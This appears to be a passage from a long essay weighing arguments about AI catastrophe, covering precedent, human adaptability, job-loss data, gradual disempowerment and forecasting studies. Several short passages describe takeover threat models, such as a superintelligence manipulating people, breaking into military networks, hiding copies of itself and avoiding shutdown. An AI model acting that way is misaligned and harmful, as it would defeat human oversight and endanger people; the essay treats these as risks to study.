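Suppose you live on one of these planets and find one eruption in the last ten periods. You should be nearly 98% confident that your planet is calm, because about 40 times as many calm planets as dangerous ones have that history. The observed rate of one in ten is therefore a good guide, even though Ćirković and colleagues are right that a survivor on a dangerous planet would often see the same history.

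Thomas also makes the point with a coin and a dog. A man tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased, and each time it lands heads there is some chance that his dog will bark. The dog never barks. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once we know how many eruptions there were, we learn nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that none killed everyone. It also doesn't matter that we couldn't have observed our own extinction. A Martian who could have watched us die out, but saw us survive, would have essentially the same evidence about eruptions as we do.

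This reasoning depends on a disputed question about what people can learn just from being who they are, particularly when a catastrophe would change how many people ever exist. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) also recommend that reasoners use all their evidence, while allowing that it could have been different. They find that the main conclusions do not depend on which observers are counted, as long as the class of observers is large enough.

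The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes little difference to estimates of natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the shadow by testing what would happen if scientific observers could appear only after some further step, such as the development of language. With a single chance step, their upper limits on the extinction rate changed by less than a factor of two. If early humans had faced very high risks, the survivors would mostly have been those who developed science quickly, and they would have seen a short history behind them. The bias becomes severe only if science almost never appears early, which they find implausible. Thomas thinks that even their small correction is unnecessary.

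An optimist may count the inventions we have survived as evidence, and a critic can't dismiss that evidence just by saying that we wouldn't be here if we hadn't survived them. A better reply is that AI may not be comparable to those inventions.

### The rising dose

The other appeal to precedent cites earlier warnings that came to nothing. Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* answers with a story about a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 milligrams, and later 500, and the patient is fine both times. The patient, who now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

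The doctor warned that some dose would kill and that nobody knew which, so a safe dose didn't refute the warning. Alexander says that critics of a California AI safety bill made the patient's mistake. They argued that people had worried about smaller AI models that turned out to be safe, so worries about larger ones were silly too.

Still, the patient does learn something from the safe doses. Suppose there are ten increasing doses, with a 50% chance that none is lethal and a 5% chance for each dose that it is the first lethal one. After nine safe doses, the chance that any of the ten is lethal has fallen from 50% to about 9%. But the chance that the next dose is lethal has risen from 5% to about 9%. The patient therefore has good reason to think the drug is probably safe, even though the doctor should be more worried about the next dose than about the first.

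The story also assumes that a lethal dose exists. This is certain for drugs, since even water is poisonous in a large enough quantity. Alexander thinks it would be just as surprising if AI never became dangerous, and gives hacking important systems and helping terrorists as examples. That is a reasonable assumption about danger in general, but the two sides disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

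### Warnings that worked and warnings that were wrong

A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on a correct warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in fridges and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of these gases. The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere has since fallen, the layer has begun to recover, and the worst harm never came.

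The "millennium bug" is harder to judge. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have confused 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, and few serious failures followed. The repairs fixed real faults, but some countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems, which suggests that the most alarming warnings were exaggerated.

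In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes. There were terrible famines in that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, and food production grew faster than population. Ehrlich can't claim that his warning prevented the disaster, because he had said that nothing could. Well before his book came out, plant breeders had also begun developing the high-yield wheat that helped to feed Asia.

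A base rate for warnings has to separate those that were wrong from those that led people to prevent the harm. In a hypothetical list of twenty warnings, twelve were wrong, six led people to prevent the harm and two came true. Disaster followed 10% of the warnings, but the danger was real in 40%. The 10% figure helps to predict whether a disaster will happen if people respond as they did before, while the 40% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to respond. The lower figure is low because people acted on six of the warnings, so it would no longer hold if people used it as a reason to ignore warnings.

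The more confident a forecaster was, the more a false alarm should reduce trust in them. Suppose you start by thinking it equally likely that the forecaster is right and that there is no danger at all. The table shows how much trust in the forecaster should remain after several occasions when nothing happens.

| Chance of disaster the forecaster gave each time | After 3 quiet occasions | After 10 quiet occasions |
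|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

Someone who repeatedly predicts near-certain disaster should lose credibility very quickly when none occurs, but ten occasions without a disaster barely count against someone who warned of a 2% chance each time.

Alexander adds that the drug analogy applies only if the risk grows. He imagines a woman who announces before every election that a Republican victory will end democracy. She can't defend herself as the doctor could, because another election doesn't in itself make a dictatorship more likely. Fidel Castro's chance of dying, however, did rise every year as he aged, even though pundits who kept predicting his imminent death deserved less trust each time.

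When a forecaster loses credibility, it is sensible to return to the estimate that the other evidence supports. For Castro, that estimate came from an actuarial table, which gives the chance of death at each age. Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to distrust his later forecasts, but it doesn't show that harvests can never fail. Likewise, a campaigner who was 90% sure that last year's AI models would be disastrous should lose most of their influence over anyone's estimate. The chance that next year's models will be dangerous depends on what those models can do and how well people can control them.

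## Whether human adaptability can be counted on

Even if AI is more dangerous than earlier inventions, people may be able to limit the harm and adjust to whatever they can't prevent. Those who count on this adaptability point to humanity's long record of doing so. To judge whether that record applies to AI, we need to know what made adjustment possible in the past.

### Von Neumann's hope and Altman's confidence

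In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on nuclear weapons and early computers, argued that the industrial revolution had been manageable because it had room to spread. Faster machines and communications let firms and states operate over larger areas, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created. By 1955 the effects of technology reached the whole planet, so there was nowhere left to expand. Nuclear weapons could also decide a war before anyone had time to devise a defence.

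Von Neumann asked whether people could adjust quickly enough. He wrote that the "most hopeful answer" was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". He didn't say this was the most likely answer. He also warned, in a passage that Nielsen quotes, that there would be no cure-all and that safety would take "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

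Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), is more confident, writing that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich so quickly that societies can consider policies they never could before. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent, since jobs changed and people found new things to do and want. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. He also thinks people will keep an advantage over AI because they care about one another and don't care much about machines.

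Altman wants developers to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. His claim that society "adapts quickly" is about sharing the technology, so even on his account adaptability is no reason to expect that anyone will solve alignment. *Thanks For the Memos*, a critical reply to his essay, objects that "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". This is the opposite of Altman's presumption, and past cases of adjustment are a better guide than either.

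### Resilience and the example of cybersecurity

Kapoor and Narayanan make a more detailed case in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main example is the internet, which made new kinds of attack possible, including worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer and caused billions of dollars in damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their programs automatically, building safer browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Societies didn't respond by restricting access to computers. For years, some of the automatic tools have been far better than people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Attackers can use them too, but defenders have better access to the systems they are protecting.

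This adjustment was painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan think earlier government action might have reduced the harm. They expect AI to upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies at particular risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer resilience to keeping dangerous models out of circulation. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay access only briefly, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could make them ineffective. Better defences would work wherever an attack came from. But a delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to fix weaknesses, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

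Someone also has to pay for resilience and organise it. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on this underwhelming, and blame procedures that let too many people block action. Their example shows that a society can adapt if it invests in its defences, but their account of the government gives reasons to doubt that it will invest soon enough.

### Four conditions for adapting

Defenders of the internet had years to improve their systems, could usually see when an attack had succeeded, and never faced an attack so destructive that nobody could learn from it. They also kept the power to rewrite software, change laws and arrest attackers. The table gives a rough judgement of whether defenders would have these advantages against four kinds of harm from AI.

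| Harm | Time to respond | Visible feedback | Survivable errors | Power to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Probably years | Good, though hiring that never happens is harder to see than layoffs | Yes, for society as a whole | Yes, while people have votes and employers need workers |
| Misuse | Perhaps months before a new capability spreads | Good after a cyberattack, poor for a secret weapons project | Usually for cyberattacks, perhaps not for an engineered pandemic | Yes, if defences are ready |
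| Gradual loss of human influence | Perhaps decades | Weak if the economy is booming | Yes at each step, but the steps may add up to a permanent loss | Shrinks as the process continues |
| Sudden loss of control | Possibly almost none | Possibly none until it is too late | Possibly not | Possibly none |

Job loss meets the conditions best and sudden loss of control meets them worst, so a society's success in coping with unemployment isn't evidence that it would cope with a hostile superintelligence.

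Human adaptability offers only partial reassurance about misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a terrorist who learns from AI how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But the internet's defenders learned mostly from past attacks, while defences against a pathogen that could kill a large part of humanity would have to work the first time.

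People may have less time to respond to every kind of harm. Nielsen agrees with von Neumann that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems science has created, but he worries that superintelligence would create such problems faster. AI could also speed up some responses, such as finding software flaws. It would probably do less to speed up a court case, a treaty negotiation or a worker's retraining.

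### Engels' pause

The appeal to adaptability should be strongest for job loss, since that is the easiest of these harms to adapt to. Altman's own example, the industrial revolution, supports him only in the long run.

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the early part of that period in Britain "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Allen compared output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices:

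| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

For about 60 years, workers produced much more but earned only a little more. Someone who started work in 1790 could easily have died before wages caught up. Some historians estimate that wages began to rise earlier, so the length of the lag is uncertain. Some workers did much worse than average. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half as power looms replaced them.

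Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New machinery was very profitable, so owners took a growing share of national income and invested much of it. By the middle of the century, they had built up enough capital to give each worker more equipment. Workers then produced more, and employers had to pay more to hire them.

The recovery therefore depended on machines that still needed workers. If a company can spend its profits on AI systems that do a whole job, further investment may not raise anyone's wages.

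### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

The best evidence for Altman's claim that people find new things to do comes from *New Frontiers* (2024), in which David Autor and colleagues used US census lists of job titles to see when new kinds of work appeared. They found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs that didn't exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician.

This change took 78 years. If it happened at a steady rate, new kinds of work replaced about 1.2% of the older kinds each year. When careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so young people could fill most of the new jobs while older workers stayed where they were. If AI caused the same change in ten years, the rate would be nearly 9% a year, and many people would have to change occupation mid-career.

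The type of technology mattered as well. Autor and colleagues used patents to separate inventions that automate a job's tasks from inventions that make its workers' output more valuable or varied. New work appeared mainly in occupations affected by the second type, and automation reduced employment in the occupations it affected. They also found that automation had reduced demand for labour more since 1980 than in the previous four decades. Technology has created an enormous amount of work, but this record doesn't guarantee that any particular technology will do the same.

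### Adapting on average

A society can adapt well to automation even when some of the workers who lose their jobs do not. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied American telephone operators, who connected calls by hand. This was one of the most common jobs for young women until AT&T, the main telephone company, installed mechanical switching in more than half of its network between 1920 and 1940. Later groups of young women were just as likely to find work as before, because secretarial and service jobs were growing. But women who were operators when the change came were more likely, a decade later, to have a lower-paid job or to have left the workforce.

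Anyone who looked only at the employment rate of young women would have seen almost no problem. When someone says that "people will adapt" to AI, we should ask whether they mean the workers who lose their jobs or the next generation.

American workers today differ greatly in how easily they could change occupations. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) project that the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. Even so, about 11 million people in declining occupations may need new ones, with a range of six to 16 million. Only about one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, and almost half may face what the report calls an "unpaved pathway". Most of the declining jobs are low-paid ones in offices, shops and transport, while much of the growth is in healthcare,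 construction and management. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, are more reassuring about the workers whose tasks AI is most likely to affect. They rated occupations by characteristics that help people through a job loss, such as savings and transferable skills. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, were both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt.

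These ratings probably work best when a few people lose their jobs at a time. An accountant's skills are useful to many employers, but they offer less protection if AI reduces hiring at all those employers in the same year.

### The missing jobs of 2026

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

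The researchers got the figure of 1.5 million by comparing the actual number of white-collar jobs, 31.9 million, with the roughly 33.4 million they projected from the 2005–19 growth trend. If growth would have slowed anyway, the true gap is smaller. They also warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Job postings provide a more specific sign of AI's influence. In the year to June 2026, the share open to beginners was 3 to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed in the wider economy.

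Other data also point to young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the largest US payroll company. After allowing for changes affecting whole firms, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The falls were mostly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assists workers, which fits the pattern Autor and colleagues found. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that graduates from the most exposed college subjects started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

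None of this amounts to a general collapse in employment. McKinsey Quarterly reports that Yale's Budget Lab, a research centre, has found no clear effect of AI on the economy as a whole, although it considers the growing gap between younger and older graduates consistent with an effect on early careers. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, could explain why the effects are still limited. They may also be an early stage of larger effects, and we can't tell which from the present figures.

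People can still respond to job loss, but they may not do it well. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for training and other help for workers, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. But its head, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the problem (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*, 2026).

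### When institutions no longer need people

In every case so far, employers and governments still needed people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system plots to take over.

They start from the fact that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Another reason, which they think is easy to overlook, is that these institutions can't function without human work. Coffee reaches a café because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and customers can buy it because they earn money too. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century. Even brutal governments have depended on people, and eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs.

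Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which calculation to make. If AI can do both, and can do almost every other mental task better than people, companies that keep humans in charge may lose business to companies that don't. Strikes would no longer put much pressure on employers, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies could spend their AI profits to influence the law and public opinion.

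Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while AI systems make more and more decisions. Economic growth looks excellent, so the usual warning signs are missing. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

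People might also stop acquiring the skills they would need to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in any skill that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does. The fall in entry-level openings could be an early example, because a company that trains no junior staff will eventually have few experienced people who can check an AI system's work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which many small disruptions weaken a society until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. If AI is weakening a society's resilience, its past resilience is a poor guide to how well it will adapt in the future.

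### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but he finds nothing in their account that counteracts these losses. In his view, people would notice what was happening, disagree about what it meant and organise against it. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

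This is a good objection to any claim that the slide would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that economic pressure would overcome it. Whether they are right depends partly on timing. Workers who strike while companies still need them can win a great deal, and voters can change the law while officials still answer to them. If people wait until AI does most of the work, they may have no leverage left.

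Jedlička also accepts that the outcome could be bad. He thinks the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", and that the most serious disruption may come from this upheaval as well as from AI itself. Resistance to AI could slow its development or lead to better laws, but it could also turn violent.

Another reply is that people can keep influence without working. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies treat them generously because they vote and own property. But retired people share laws and elections with workers on whom the state still depends, and nobody has seen what happens when a state needs almost none of its citizens.

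Oil-rich states are a partial test because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes on work. Many political scientists think this makes governments less accountable, though others dispute it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions may survive if people build them before the money arrives. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a serious possibility but not an inevitable result of automation.

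### Chances to step in

Some optimists argue that people will have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument in roughly this form:

- Premise: Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to shut it down.
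- Premise: At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
- Conclusion: People can prevent the catastrophe.

The first opportunity to prevent a disaster comes before a dangerous system is built, and Pinker said of a doomsday computer, "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI was killing them and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

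Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would give little protection, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Their argument is persuasive for superintelligence as they define it, a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything. A less capable system might manage some of these things and fail at others, and people could then still stop it. The later checkpoints are therefore most useful against less dangerous systems.

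Human adaptability looks more promising in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but people would have to recognise the danger beforehand and agree not to build it. New abilities can appear in AI models without warning, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. This is only moderate evidence of how companies would act in future, since they may not have thought the 2023 models were dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI did slow some training after the incidents of 2026. Visible failures can evidently change what companies do, as long as the early ones are small enough to survive.

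Even if both premises are true, it follows only that people can prevent a catastrophe, not that they probably will. Like the routes in the survival stories, the checkpoints could fail together, for instance during a race between companies or countries.

Gradual disempowerment may offer no clear point at which to intervene. No one has to decide to automate the whole economy, because thousands of firms can each decide to replace some of their own staff. A government that wanted such a point would have to create one, for instance by choosing in advance which decisions must stay with people and what fall in wages' share of national income would trigger new taxes or payments. The government would be wise to do this while it still depends on the people the rules would protect.

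## What studies of forecasters and debaters have found

A society is more likely to step in early if the people who study AI can agree on how dangerous it is, but so far they can't. Researchers have studied why, and enough time has passed to check some of each side's forecasts.

### Eight weeks of argument

In the summer of 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity between experts in AI and other fields and superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the subject and needed more than a couple of months to discuss it while also answering a dozen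 other questions.

The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and identify evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results, which later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the team expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended people for this group.

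The sceptics read Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
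| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest forecasts at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |
| Median chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

After eight weeks, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Forecasts changed little, and the arguments may not have caused even those changes. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Another had learned more about how often animals went extinct after humans arrived. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

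Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The way participants were recruited explains some of it. The sceptics had already heard arguments for worrying during the tournament and had kept their forecasts below 1%, and many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety. People chosen in this way are unlikely to change their minds quickly. The study shows that informed people can go on disagreeing after long discussion, but a sample of 22 is too small to show how common this is.

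Scholars in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Many had come to a more nuanced view while keeping their original theory.

Rosenberg and colleagues also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI permanently took control but left billions of people alive wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had moved some probability from catastrophe to such a takeover. The concerned group's 20% is therefore probably lower than their estimate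 for all outcomes they would consider an irrecoverable loss.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change people's estimates of the long-term risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

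This is a tiny improvement, but no single question could easily do much better. A person's forecast is already an average of the forecasts they would make after each possible answer. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast rises to 29.7%:

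$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% \approx 25\%$$

By the study's standards, that is a fairly informative question, but the most likely result is still a small move away from agreement. In the matching example, a sceptic who starts at 1% would raise their forecast only to about 3.4% after an alarming development that had a 20% chance of happening.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. Concerned participants would learn most from the progress of alignment research, while sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Theory rarely persuaded the sceptics, but they said that real demonstrations would. The concerned group would worry less if nobody had found the dangerous abilities in METR's tests by 2030. Both groups therefore named results that would count against their own views.

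### A slow world or a new species

Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to what each group took as normal. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Eight weeks of discussion didn't resolve this difference in reference class, which also divides people who argue from past inventions from those who argue from past extinctions.

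The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary that this follows from the burden of proof, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come. Another reader accepted the explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. This reader saw the arguments' failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as a very strong sign that the arguments were weak.

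The arguments did not persuade the superforecasters, which is some evidence against the arguments. But most research on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, so we don't know how well the superforecasters' skill carries over to forecasts about 2100.

The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045.

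So the groups disagreed widely about timing. But the thousand-year question also covered more kinds of harm, including a halving of the population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, so a sceptic could give it 30% while thinking extinction unlikely. It is also unclear why the sceptics expected such capable AI by 2100 but thought humans would stay in charge for about 350 years after that. Some of them argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that a long list of tasks would still need people.

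### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong studied the debate by analysing interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, rather than by bringing opponents together. They extracted 1,943 conclusions that guests had reached about the risks and effects of AI.

Language models summarised what each guest said about AI. Two models then separately broke each summary into conclusions and premises, and a third compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. They also added premises the guest had left unstated, and about three quarters of the conclusions needed at least one.

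The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for the premises that clashed. They called a clash a root disagreement if it didn't depend on any of the others. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually, so developers can add safeguards as they go, and that good AI systems can be used against rogue ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between them but only three roots:

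- Will progress be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Can good AI systems make the failures of bad ones recoverable?
- People have always found countermeasures to new technologies, but does that record apply to a disaster that leaves no second chance?

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, so none of the roots of their disagreement is about values. The table shows that this is typical by comparing how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments with how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

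| Kind of premise | Extinction: share of premises | Extinction: share of roots | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements over extinction were about causes or forecasts, although only about two fifths of the premises were. This is mildly encouraging, because people can study causes and wait to see whether forecasts come true. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but there were too few such arguments to be sure.

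In the debate about jobs, optimists relied heavily on precedent. Seventeen guests argued that automating routine tasks moves people into higher-level work, and others pointed out that new jobs have made up for lost ones in the past. Some pessimists replied that AI can do the thinking too, so the old pattern won't repeat. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI or automation will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread widely, whether the labour market will recover without government help, and what society owes the people who lose out.

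Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to argue at greater length, as they would if they thought the burden of proof was on them. The difference could also arise because harm takes more steps to explain. Cowen distrusts the pessimists' long chains of reasoning, but the optimists on this podcast used almost as many premises.

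Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check the arguments that the models extracted from 30 of the summaries. In November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. After improvements to the method, they both fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments from the same summaries. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary, but weaker evidence that the summaries were complete or that the models classified the disagreements correctly.

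One classification looks doubtful. Andreessen implies that the claim that AI could destroy humanity is extraordinary, while Yudkowsky describes how an AI system might escape and do it. The models classified this disagreement as a consequence of a more basic one, about whether the story of AI catastrophe is self-contradictory. But someone could agree that Yudkowsky's story is coherent and still think it extraordinary.

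The sample is also narrow. One host with a technical background chose the guests, and many of them are researchers or company heads. People who object to AI on religious or political grounds may be rare among them, and a broader sample might have disagreed more about values. Guests may also not give their real reasons in public. And since most of the opponents never spoke to each other on the podcast, a short conversation might have resolved some of their disagreements. In the adversarial collaboration, the two groups did talk to each other, and they also disagreed mainly about what AI would do, not about what would be good.

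### Forecasts that have come due

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the progress in AI that actually occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
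| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030.

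By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result should raise the odds we give the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of nearly four. Language models improved faster than people expected, which probably explains most of each of the four results. Because the results aren't independent, multiplying their ratios to get a factor of about 65 would overstate the evidence for the experts' picture.

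The presumption of slow change was more accurate for climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on climate technology.

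The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, which favors both rules.

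A forecaster who assumes that little will change will therefore often do well, and a superforecaster would understandably start there. For AI, the two simple rules, expecting the same level of ability as before and expecting the same rate of improvement, give very different answers because the trend is steep. Someone who says that they are "just going by the past" has to decide which rule they mean.

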